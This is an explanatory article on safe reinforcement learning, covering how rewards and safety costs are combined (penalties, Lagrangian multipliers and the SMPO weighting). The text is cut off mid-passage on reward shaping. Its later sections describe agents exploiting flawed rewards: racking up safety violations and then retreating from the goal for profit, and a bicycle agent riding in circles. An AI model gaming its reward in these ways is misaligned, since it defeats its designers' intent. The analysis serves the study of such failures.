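# Cost-modulated rewards in safe reinforcement learning, and what goes wrong when reward and cost are mixed

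## Rewards, costs and the ways of combining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing its task. The aim of training is to find the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of large language models.

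A task reward omits anything the designer didn't think to score, which often includes damage. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal, the cost, which records safety violations at each step. Most learning algorithms maximise a single quantity, so the designer has to decide how to combine the two. A cost-modulated reward multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as cost rises, or replaces it with a large negative number once cost passes a threshold. The designer can also subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, or leave the reward unchanged and set a limit on cost. The same agent can behave quite differently under these schemes, and not always as the designer intended.

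### A delivery robot and a hazard zone

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a door on the far side of a yard. Part of the yard is a hazard zone where forklifts cross. The robot can reach the door in five steps by going through the zone, or in ten by going around it.

The state, s, is the robot's situation at a given step: where it stands and whether it still has the parcel. The action, a, is the move it makes next. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so a policy can be random, and the robot may take one route on some trips and the other on the rest. The reward, r, is 10 on the step that delivers the parcel and 0 on every other step. To turn a string of rewards into one score, the designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and counts a reward that arrives t steps later at γᵗ of its face value. The return of a policy is the expected discounted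 sum:

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.95, the shortcut's return is 0.95⁴ × 10, or about 8.15, and the detour's is 0.95⁹ × 10, or about 6.30. The shortcut's return is higher only because later rewards are discounted more, so a policy that maximizes return alone drives through the forklifts on every trip. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

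Now add the cost, c. It is 1 on every step inside the hazard zone and 0 elsewhere. The shortcut spends three steps in the zone, so its cumulative cost J_c, the expected sum of the costs over a trip, is 3. The detour's is 0. The owner of the yard sets a budget, d, and allows an average cost of 1 per trip. The task has become a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

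If the robot only chooses between the two routes, its best policy is to take the shortcut on one trip in three. Its average cost is then exactly 1 and its return about 6.92. This correctly solves the problem as written, though the owner may find it odd.

The standard treatment of such problems predates deep learning. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Routledge's contents list for the book includes a chapter on flow control in a single-server queue and several sections on a Lagrangian approach, the mathematics behind the adaptive multiplier described below. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* defines a CMDP more plainly as an MDP with several reward functions, one of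 which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies may do.

Authors differ on whether to discount the cost as well as the reward. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, discount both at the same rate. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, judge finished policies by the undiscounted total cost over an episode (one complete run of the task), with a budget of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The robot's budget here also limits the undiscounted total.

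### Four ways to combine the two numbers

The simplest is a fixed penalty. The agent receives

r′ = r − λc

where λ is a price on cost that the designer chooses before training. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, rewards and costs add up neatly when they share a discount factor: the discounted sum of r′ is the return minus λ times the discounted cost. The robot's three steps in the zone have a discounted cost of 2.71, so the shortcut is now worth 8.15 − 2.71λ against 6.30 for the detour. The two routes break even at λ ≈ 0.68. At a lower price the robot always takes the shortcut, and at a higher price it never does.

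With a fixed penalty, the designer must choose λ, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost, before seeing the trained agent, and the right value is hard to guess. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and tried the same few values of λ on all of them. For the four-legged Ant, λ = 0.1 worked well: torque fell from 36.7% to 16.6% and the robot kept about three quarters of its reward. With the same value, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, earned a reward of −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 without the penalty. The Humanoid's torque hardly changed with either λ = 0.1 or λ = 100.

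*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a later sweep, which tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest multiplier that kept return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. Part of this spread only reflects differences in the size of the rewards, but the designer must still find the multiplier separately for each task.

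One variant penalises only the cost above the budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with smooth penalties, such as the square of this excess, the penalised problem generally matches the constrained one exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink at the budget match it exactly at a finite coefficient, under extra conditions.

A cost-dependent weight multiplies the reward where the fixed penalty subtracts from it:

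r′ = w(Ĉ) · r

Here Ĉ is the cost so far in the episode plus a forecast of the cost still to come, and w is a function that falls as Ĉ rises. In Zhang and Guo's method, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), the weight is 1 at zero cost, 0 at the budget and negative beyond it. The designer no longer has to set a penalty per unit of cost, but must choose the shape of the curve and supply a forecast of future cost accurate enough to base the weight on. In the robot example, the weight has no effect inside the zone because the reward there is 0. It takes effect only at the door, where the shortcut's total cost of 3 exceeds the budget of 1, so the weight is negative and the robot is penalized for delivering the parcel.

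The third approach is to replace the reward outright:

r′ = r if Ĉ ≤ d, and r′ = −N otherwise

Zhang and Guo start from this rule, with N very large, and derive their weight as a smooth approximation to it. Other designers base the penalty only on the cost already incurred. The robot would then exceed its budget on its second step in the zone and receive −N on every step from then on, including the delivery. A related method ends the episode at the first violation. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) justifies this by arguing that an ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so an agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation. If the robot's trip ends when it exceeds its budget, it never reaches the door, and its return is 0, compared with 6.30 for the detour. With the −N penalty, the designer has to make N large enough to outweigh anything the agent could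 gain by continuing. Early termination deters the agent through the loss of future reward, so it works only if enough reward remains to be lost.

Under either version the robot never takes the shortcut, even on one trip in three. Each shortcut trip overspends, and the rule punishes each trip by itself. Compare the fourth approach, which keeps the CMDP's limit on the average and lets the price of cost adjust during training. It works with the Lagrangian, the return minus a charge for exceeding the budget:

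L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training updates the policy to raise L and updates λ, now the multiplier, to lower it. The designer sets the cost budget instead of λ, and an owner or a regulator can at least discuss the budget in terms of violations. The designer still has to tune a step size for the multiplier and often a ceiling on it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* used its sweep to set such a ceiling, so an adaptive multiplier does not remove the need for trial runs.

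The four are not interchangeable, although λ may seem to play the same part in the first and the last. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example in which even the best fixed multiplier does not select the policy the constraint calls for.

### How the multiplier moves

After each round of training the algorithm estimates the current policy's cumulative cost and updates the multiplier:

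λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is the step size. If the agent is over budget, the bracket is positive and the price of cost goes up. If there is room to spare, the price comes down. The maximum with 0 keeps a long spell of safe driving from pushing λ below zero, at which point the agent would be earning a bonus for entering the hazard zone.

Let the robot start with λ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and d = 1, and suppose it has time to find its best route between updates. At a price of 0.5, below the break-even point of 0.68, it takes the shortcut, so J_c = 3 and the update gives

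max(0, 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 1)) = 0.7

At 0.7 the detour is the better route. The robot goes round, J_c drops to 0, and the next update gives

max(0, 0.7 + 0.1 × (0 − 1)) = 0.6

That is below break-even, and the robot returns to the shortcut. If the updates continue, λ cycles through 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and the robot takes the shortcut in one round out of three. Its average cost over a whole cycle is exactly 1, but it never learns the policy that solves the CMDP, which mixes the routes. Instead, it alternates between a policy that costs three times the budget and one that uses none of it.

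Real training is less regular, but it can also oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. One remedy is to update the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a tool from engineering. The plain update only accumulates past excesses, but a PID controller also responds to the size of the present excess and how fast it is changing, which damps the swings.

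Tessler and colleagues brought the penalised reward and the moving multiplier together in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy. In their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), the agent learns from r − λc with the current λ, and three things change at three speeds. The critic, a network that predicts future penalised reward, learns fastest. The policy follows it, and the multiplier moves slowest, so that at any moment the policy faces a nearly constant price. The policy learns from discounted costs, while the multiplier answers to the original constraint as measured over whole episodes. (The robot's arithmetic has the same split: the break-even price comes from the discounted cost of 2.71 and the updates from the plain cost of 3.)

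RCPO provably converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that the true constraint holds wherever the discounted cost has a local minimum. In the torque experiments, three of the six robots finished slightly above the 25% limit, the worst being HalfCheetah at 26.7%. HalfCheetah still collected a reward of 1,547.1, whereas its reward was negative under both of the fixed penalties that satisfied the limit. The adaptive penalty was therefore worth having, though an engineer with a firm limit would want to aim somewhat below it.

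### What the limit applies to

A budget of 1 can mean several things, and much confusion in the field comes from failing to distinguish them. C is the total cost of a single episode, and J_c is its average.

The CMDP above requires the average cost to stay within the budget, E[C] ≤ d. Tetteh and Fleming show that a policy can meet this constraint even though some of its episodes far exceed the budget. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. The multiplier cannot correct this, because its update depends only on J_c − d and is therefore the same for any two policies with the same mean cost. The pattern also appears in experiments. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, three runs of an established method, Constrained Policy Optimization,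 had a mean cost of 19 against the budget of 25, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

A stricter requirement is that every episode stay within the budget, P(C ≤ d) = 1. *Saute RL* (2022) calls a problem of this form an almost surely constrained MDP, where "almost surely" means "with probability 1". *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an everyday example of a cumulative limit: an electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds before the next charging station. Limiting average use is not enough, because a car that had charge to spare on nine trips could run out on the tenth and still meet the limit on average. The delivery robot's mixed policy fails in the same way, since each shortcut trip has a cost of 3 against a budget of 1. To keep every trip within budget, the robot has to go around the zone, unless it can find a path that enters the zone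 for only a single step.

Some constraints forbid the agent from ever entering certain states. If U is the set of these states, the probability of ever being in U must be 0. A limit on total cost is unsuitable here because it allows trade-offs between one moment and another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) contrasts such limits with those that apply at each step, where a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another. For example, driving 20 under the speed limit later does not make up for driving 20 over it past a school.

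Wachi and colleagues list a "state constraint" that bounds the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states by a threshold. Unless the threshold is zero, this is the average requirement again, with visits in place of cost. They separately list a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The chance of at least one visit is never greater than the expected number of visits, so a designer who holds the expected (undiscounted) number to 0.01 per trip also holds the chance of any visit to 1% or less. Limiting the chance of a visit to 1% doesn't guarantee an expected number of 0.01 or less, because an agent that rarely enters unsafe states may stay there for a long time when it does.

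With a budget of zero, the differences disappear. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means zero cost in every episode, apart from events of probability zero, and if every unsafe state carries a cost, the agent never enters one. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues on this basis that zero is the right budget wherever a violation stands for a wrecked robot or a car accident. On this view, a positive budget makes an arbitrary amount of acceptable risk part of the problem, and designers often end up choosing the amount by what lets the agent learn. The argument is good where safe behaviour is available, but sometimes it may not be. Tessler and colleagues also tested RCPO on a grid world in which a Mars rover crosses rocky ground. The shorter path runs past more rocks, and the rover occasionally moves in a random direction regardless of the action it chose. Such a rover may have no route that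 rules out a crash, and the limits they set, a failure probability of at most 0.01 in one version and 0.5 in the other, allow some crashes.

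## How a cost-modulated reward is built and trained

The weight that penalised the delivery robot at the door comes from SMPO, which Zhang and Guo proposed in April 2025. SMPO takes a budget, as a CMDP does, but it has no multiplier and never solves a constrained problem. Instead, it changes the reward so that an ordinary learning algorithm, which doesn't handle constraints, should end up within the budget. The paper is a preprint, and no revision, peer-reviewed publication or follow-up seems to have appeared since, so the only support for the method is still Zhang and Guo's own paper.

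### Cost already incurred and cost to come

Zhang and Guo object that earlier penalties depend only on the cost an agent has already incurred, not on the cost it is about to incur. For example, two robots may each have used 24 of a cost budget of 25, while one faces open floor and the other is rolling towards a cluster of hazards. A penalty based only on past cost gives both the same reward, and the second robot's reward changes only after it incurs more cost. Zhang and Guo add that earlier methods treat the penalised reward as a fixed number when they update the policy, so the update doesn't account for how changing the policy would change the penalty.

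The first complaint is only partly fair to RCPO, one of the methods it criticizes. Tessler and colleagues penalize the reward at each step only for that step's cost, but their critic's value estimates include later penalties, so an action that leads towards hazards gets a lower value before the robot reaches any of them. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which Zhang and Guo don't cite, is closer to the practice that the complaint describes. It leaves the task signal unchanged until the agent has used up its budget, then replaces it with a bad constant. Even so, the agent observes how much budget remains, so its value estimates can reflect a likely overrun.

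Earlier methods look ahead through their value estimates. SMPO puts the forecast into the reward itself, so the reward falls while the agent can still avoid a violation. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted violations to scale the agent's actions instead of its rewards.

### The safety critic

SMPO's forecast comes from a safety critic, a neural network written Qᶜ(s, a). It estimates the discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safe methods that train a policy alongside a critic usually have one critic for reward and another for cost.

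Zhang and Guo describe two earlier safety critics. One estimated the probability of a future violation and stopped policy updates when the estimate passed a threshold. The other made the agent redraw its action until the estimate was low enough. Both were part of methods that tolerated no violations. SMPO compares its forecast with a budget, so the forecast must be an amount of cost, not just a sign that a violation is likely.

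For each recorded step, SMPO computes a target for the critic:

target = c_t + γ × (average of Qᶜ(s_{t+1}, a) over the policy's possible next actions a)

This is the cost of the step just taken plus the discounted forecast from the next state. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating future reward, uses the best next action here because the agent is trying to maximise reward. The agent isn't trying to maximise cost, so SMPO averages over the actions that the policy would actually take. The critic then adjusts its own parameters to minimise the average of

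(Qᶜ − target)² + β(Qᶜ)²

The first part is the squared error. The second is a regulariser that penalises large forecasts, with coefficient β = 0.1. Zhang and Guo include it to prevent the critic from overestimating future risk. They write λ for this coefficient, but it is unrelated to the λ in a fixed penalty.

The regulariser has a large effect despite its small coefficient. For a given target, the loss is smallest at Qᶜ = target/(1 + β), about 9% below the target. Each target also includes the forecast for the next state, which the regulariser has already shrunk, so the reductions compound. A critic that fitted this loss exactly would discount future cost by γ/(1 + β) per step, which is 0.9 when γ = 0.99. If an agent averages one violation every 20 steps, its true discounted future cost is 0.05/0.01 = 5, but the regularised forecast is 0.05/0.11, or about 0.45. A real network will fit the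 loss only roughly, but the regulariser will still push its forecasts down.

The main danger may be underestimation rather than overestimation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost critics of two established methods with the true discounted cost, measured by averaging over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated the cost during training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect. A critic's errors go in both directions, but a policy that is learning to reduce cost tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, name the same bias as a cause of constraint violations in methods that reuse data from older policies. Neither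 group studied SMPO, and Zhang and Guo do not compare their critic's predictions with the actual costs. If SMPO has the same bias, the regulariser makes it worse.

### Replacing a cliff with a curve

At each step SMPO adds the forecast to the cost so far:

x = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{t−1} + Qᶜ(s_t, a_t)

The past part of x is a plain sum, but the forecast is discounted, so x is not quite the expected total for the episode. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37, and one 500 steps ahead counts as less than 0.01.

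The ideal rule is the replacement rule from the previous section, applied to x: the agent keeps its reward up to the budget d and receives −N beyond it. The trouble is that this rule is a cliff. Everywhere except at the edge, a small change in the forecast leaves the reward exactly as it was, so an algorithm that learns by following slopes can't tell which way to move. Zhang and Guo therefore multiply the reward by a smooth weight:

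f(x) = [b^d/(b^d − 1)] · [1 − b^(x − d)]

The base b is a constant greater than 1, and the paper uses b = 3 with d = 25. The first factor makes f(0) exactly 1. At these settings, that factor differs from 1 by about one part in a trillion, so the weight is effectively 1 − 3^(x − 25). The power of 3 is negligible well below the budget, equals 1 at the budget, and triples with every further unit of cost.

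| Past plus predicted cost, x | Ideal rule, for a reward of 1 | Weight f(x) | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.996 | −0.005 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | −1.10 |
| 26 | −N | −2 | −3.30 |
| 27 | −N | −8 | −9.89 |

The curve is stricter than the ideal rule just below the budget and more lenient just above it. An agent on course for exactly 25 violations is within the budget, but its reward falls to zero. An agent on course for 26 loses twice its reward, which is far smaller than the ideal rule's very large penalty of −N.

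The base b sets how closely the curve follows the cliff. For a budget of this size, the weight is about 1 − 1/b one unit below the limit and 1 − b one unit above it. These values are 0.5 and −1 with b = 2, and 0.75 and −3 with b = 4. The first factor also matters when the budget is small. The delivery robot has d = 1, so with b = 3 the factor is 3/2, and the shortcut's cost of 3 gives a weight of 1.5 × (1 − 9) = −12. The 10 points for delivering the parcel become −120 if the robot takes the shortcut, while the detour still earns the full 10.

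SMPO clips the forecast to the range from 0 to d before computing the weight. The lower limit is redundant, because the critic's output layer can't produce a negative number. The upper limit protects against wildly high forecasts, including ones that would make the power of b too large for the computer to store. For example, in an episode with no cost so far, a forecast of 60 would give a weight of about −5 × 10¹⁶ without the upper limit, but clipping makes x 25 and the weight 0.

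The clip also limits the effect of predicted cost. If the agent has incurred no cost yet, x can't exceed d, so the weight can't be negative, however high the predicted cost. A forecast alone can therefore cancel the reward but can't turn it into a penalty. The clip does not apply to past cost, so the weight keeps falling as violations accumulate. It can fall to −2 after one actual violation and to −8 after two.

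### Two terms in the policy gradient

Zhang and Guo build SMPO on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy, here a neural network with parameters θ, by gradient steps. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the expected reward fastest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a given action in a given state does not depend on θ, and the update raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers the probability of the others.

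In SMPO it does. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of γᵗ f(x_t) r_t, and x_t contains a forecast of what this very policy will do next. If the policy changes, the same action in the same state can earn a different reward. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ f(x_t) r_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ γᵗ r_t f′(x_t) ∇Qᶜ(s_t, a_t) ]

The first term is the usual policy gradient with the weighted reward in place of the plain one. The second accounts for the policy's influence on the weight. It multiplies the slope of the weight, f′, by how much the forecast changes with θ. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) earlier covered rewards that depend directly on the policy's parameters. Its update also includes the gradient of the reward, and its convergence results still hold as long as that gradient stays bounded. Zhang and Guo expect the extra term to speed up learning.

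To compute ∇Qᶜ, they differentiate the formula for the critic's target:

∇Qᶜ(s_t, a_t) ≈ γ × (average over next actions a of Qᶜ(s_{t+1}, a) ∇log π(a|s_{t+1}))

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at a step where x = 24. From the next state, it is equally likely to go left, with a predicted cost of 3, or right, with a predicted cost of 5. Raising the probability of going left by one percentage point lowers the forecast by 0.02 (ignoring the discount). The slope at x = 24 is −0.37, so the present reward rises by about 0.007. If x were 10, the same change would raise the reward by roughly a billionth. The second term therefore matters only when the agent is within a few violations of its budget or already over it.

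The policy affects the forecast through every action from the next step to the end of the episode, but this calculation includes only the effect of the next action and treats the predicted costs after it as fixed. Zhang and Guo's formulas also don't account for the clip. When the raw forecast is above d, a small change to the policy leaves the clipped value at d, so strictly speaking the second term should be zero.

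The first term is also odd because, as printed, it multiplies each action's gradient by the reward of that step alone. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the gradient by the total discounted reward, so that early actions get credit or blame for what happens later. Under the printed formula, the delivery robot would not learn to avoid entering the hazard zone, because that decision earns 0 at its own step and the −120 at the door would discourage only the last move. The formula is probably shorthand, since PPO normally uses a critic to help give each action credit for later rewards. But Zhang and Guo do not explain how the modulated reward enters PPO's own update, so anyone who reimplements SMPO from the paper has to work that out.

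### A budget that starts at double

At the start of training the safety critic is a poor forecaster, and its mistakes could wipe out rewards that the agent deserves. An agent under a tight limit may also settle into a safe corner before it has learned to do the task. For both reasons, SMPO starts with a looser budget and tightens it over the first e_max epochs, or rounds of training. In epoch e the budget is

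d′ = (η − (η − 1) · min(e, e_max)/e_max) · d

Zhang and Guo set η = 2 and e_max = 50, so the budget starts at 50 and falls by half a violation per epoch until it reaches 25. Each epoch has 30,000 steps, so this takes 1.5 million of the 10 million steps, and the budget stays at 25 for the rest.

In each epoch, SMPO first clears its stored data and runs the current policy, for about 30 episodes if each lasts the full 1,000 steps. It records the past cost and the clipped forecast at every step. Then it computes the weighted rewards from these records and updates the critic and the policy together. The weights use the forecasts recorded when the agent acted, so an improvement in the critic doesn't affect them until the next epoch.

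Although the budget falls linearly, most of the drop in reward happens within six epochs. For an agent whose total x is 30, the weight on the reward is still 0.89 at epoch 36, then falls to 0 by epoch 40 and −2 by epoch 42. The drop would come earlier for an agent with a higher total.

With 30 full episodes per epoch, the loose start also permits about 19,000 more violations over the first 50 epochs than a constant budget of 25 would. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot each one could be a collision.

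### What SMPO spares the designer

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against a fixed trade-off between reward and hazard. The right penalty is hard to choose before training, and even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not ensure safety during training.

SMPO has no λ to choose. Doubling all the rewards also doubles every weighted reward and leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a designer using a fixed penalty would have to double λ as well. SMPO does less well on safety during training, because its schedule deliberately relaxes the limit at the start.

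SMPO is also meant to anticipate future cost. For the agent with one violation every 20 steps, past cost alone reaches 25 at step 500. Adding an accurate discounted forecast of 5 brings x to 25 at step 400, so the reward vanishes 100 steps sooner. With the fully regularised forecast of 0.45, it vanishes only 9 steps sooner than with past cost alone. The regulariser's coefficient could therefore determine whether SMPO differs much from a penalty on past cost.

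Besides that coefficient, the designer chooses the starting multiple of the budget, the number of epochs over which it tightens, and the base b. Zhang and Guo used the same values in all six of their test environments, and tried b = 2, 3 and 4 in two of them to see how reward trades off against cost. But all six belong to Safety Gym and share a budget of 25. Counting each violation as 10 instead of 1, and raising the budget to 250 to match, would have the same effect on the weight as raising b from 3 to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, making the curve almost as sharp as the cliff it was meant to replace. A designer who measures cost in other units, such as joules or newtons, therefore has to choose b again.

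## What the formula does when rewards are negative, costs run over or estimates are wrong

SMPO's weight falls from 1 to 0 as an agent's past and predicted cost, x, approaches the budget, and is negative beyond it. With Zhang and Guo's settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the formula gives undesirable results for some inputs. These results are calculated from the formula, and Zhang and Guo report none of them as failures of a trained agent. Their agents' average costs stayed close to the budget.

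### Negative and zero rewards

Suppose an agent is heading for one violation more than its budget allows, so that x = 26 and the weight is −2. A reward of 0.01 becomes −0.02, which is the intended penalty. But a reward of −0.01 becomes +0.02, so the agent gains by doing what the task reward discourages. A reward of 0 stays 0 however high the cost. The replacement rule that the weight approximates avoids both problems, because it gives −N whatever the original reward was. Zhang and Guo mention the need for positive rewards only in passing, when they write that the weight approximates the rule if it multiplies "the original positive reward".

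The assumption fails in Safety Gym, where they tested the method. According to Ray and colleagues, all the benchmark tasks pay a reward at every step, and in the Goal task this is "a bonus for moving towards the goal". That leaves open what happens when the robot moves away. The documentation of the successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, gives the formula:

r = (D_last − D_now) × β

D_last and D_now are the robot's distances from the goal before and after the step, and β is a constant. The page states that moving farther away brings a negative reward. The settings in *engine.py*, the file that builds Safety Gym's environments, are consistent with this. They multiply the distance moved toward the goal by a reward constant, which is 1 by default. Four of SMPO's six test environments are Goal tasks.

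A robot that has exceeded its cost limit therefore earns reward by driving away from the goal. In this simulator that might do little harm by itself, since the hazards lie in a limited area that the robot would soon leave. The bigger problem is that the reward for retreating grows as the robot goes further over the limit. At x = 30 the weight is −242, so a retreat of 0.01 earns 2.42. Ray and colleagues' plots for PointGoal1 show returns of up to about 25 for a whole episode, so ten steps of retreat would earn about as much as 1,000 steps of doing the task well. The robot could reach x = 30 by parking in a hazard for 30 steps, and it would lose no reward by doing so because the reward for standing still is 0. Under this formula, running up a large cost and then driving away scores far better than reaching goals, and the default settings include no walls that would stop the robot.

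An agent may never learn this. If it is heading for the goal, its first violations beyond the budget make its rewards negative, so an algorithm that learns in small steps will usually move the policy back toward fewer violations. The average costs Zhang and Guo report suggest that this happened with their agents.

A task with only negative rewards has no such protection. Designers often give an agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, to make it hurry. Under SMPO's weight, the agent would lose 0.67 per step at x = 24 and nothing at x = 25. At x = 26 it would gain 2 per step until it reached the goal, so it would do better by staying away. Every violation, starting with the first, increases its reward, so small changes in behaviour lead straight to the worst behaviour.

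### Weights in the billions

SMPO clips the predicted cost at 25 but does not clip past cost or the sum of the two, x. If an agent has committed 20 violations and the critic predicts 25 or more, x is 45 and the weight is 1 − 3²⁰, or about −3.5 billion, so a reward of 0.01 becomes a penalty of about 35 million.

A prediction that high would have to be an error, because a critic that fitted its regularised loss exactly would predict only 1/0.11, or about 9, even for an agent that commits a violation at every step. Adding 9 to a past cost of 20 gives a weight of about −80, which is large but manageable. The extreme case is most likely early in training, when the critic is worst, although the budget is looser then, so x has to reach 70 to give the same weight.

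One such step can still spoil a round of training, because many programs that run PPO rescale each batch of training signals to a standard deviation of 1. If a batch of 30,000 steps contains one value of −35 million and the rest are around 0.01, the standard deviation is about 200,000. Rescaling then shrinks the difference between a step towards the goal and a step away from it from 0.02 to about one ten-millionth, so the agent would learn almost nothing about its task from that batch.

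Past cost alone, without the critic's forecast, can produce the same effect. With a budget of 25, the power of 3 exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold once x reaches 106. Costs that high occur in these tasks. For PointGoal2, Ray and colleagues plot the cost rate on a scale that runs to 0.2 a step, or 200 violations an episode. Clipping the forecast can't prevent this overflow, because the agent has already exceeded the budget.

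### A forecast with a short horizon

An agent that uses up a budget of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps has a cost of 0.025 per step. Its true discounted future cost is 2.5, and the regularised forecast is 0.025/0.11, or about 0.23. Both are far below the 25 violations still to come at the start of the episode. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the critic a horizon of roughly 100 steps, a tenth of an episode, and the regulariser cuts this to about 10 steps.

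Near the end of an episode the error reverses and the forecast is too high, because the critic's published target makes no exception for the final step and, by default, a Safety Gym agent doesn't observe how many steps remain. At step 950 our steady agent has a past cost of 23.75 and will finish at 25, exactly on budget. An accurate discounted forecast adds 2.5, so x is 26.25 and the weight is about −3. This agent would receive negative weights for the last 100 steps of every episode, reaching about −14 at the end. With the regularised forecast, only the last 9 steps or so have negative weights, and they are small. The regulariser makes the agent short-sighted early in the episode, but it also prevents most of these undeserved penalties near the end.

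That might be one reason why agents trained without the regulariser earned less reward for much of training in Zhang and Guo's tests on two of the tasks. It doesn't explain why the gap had closed by the end. Zhang and Guo's explanation is that the regulariser stabilises the critic.

The constraint in their problem statement is different again because it discounts every cost from the start of the episode. An agent could satisfy it with a violation every four steps, or 250 an episode, because 0.25/0.01 = 25. Their experiments use the undiscounted total, and SMPO's x is much closer to that than to the stated constraint.

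The second term of SMPO's policy gradient is another source of error because it moves the policy towards actions with lower predicted cost, which may not have lower real cost. Suppose that going left leads to 5 violations but the critic predicts 3, while going right leads to 4 and the critic predicts 5. Each percentage point of probability that moves from right to left lowers the predicted cost by 0.02 and raises the real cost by 0.01. New data should eventually correct the critic, but until then this term favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Gao and colleagues measured the same selection effect in other methods.

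If the reward is negative, the second term reverses direction and the update moves the policy towards actions with higher predicted cost. This is because the weight's slope is also negative, so multiplying it by the reward gives a positive number. It can happen while the agent is still within its budget. At x = 24, a higher predicted cost shrinks the weight on a negative reward, so the agent loses less.

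### A reward that depends on a hidden total

The same move from the same place can earn 0.01 in one episode and −0.26 in another, depending on whether the agent has already committed 10 violations or 28. The agent would need to know its running total to tell these cases apart. Safety-Gymnasium lists the distances to goals, hazards and vases as the specific observations for the Goal task. *engine.py* has an option, off by default, to observe the fraction of steps remaining, but no option to observe the cost so far. Zhang and Guo's policy takes only the state, and they don't mention adding the running total to the state.

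An agent that cannot see the total has to choose one behaviour for both cases, based on the average reward. At a past cost of 28, ignoring the forecast, the weight is 1 − 3³ = −26. If more than 1 in 27 of the agent's visits to a place are at that cost and the rest are at low cost, the average weight there is negative. The agent learns to avoid making progress from that place, even in episodes with plenty of budget left. Adding the remaining budget to the agent's observations would fix this, but would not correct the sign or scale of the weight.

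### The bicycle that went in circles

Researchers were changing rewards and getting unexpected behaviour long before anyone used costs to change them. In reward shaping, a designer adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn a task whose real reward comes late. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

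*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a row of positions and a goal worth 100 at one end. Each step has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step toward the goal now earns 2 and a step away loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more than the goal is worth. Subtracting 3 for every step away from the goal fixes this, because each round trip then loses 2, as it did originally.

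The slides are about a theorem that generalises this cure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved it and traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that break its condition. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

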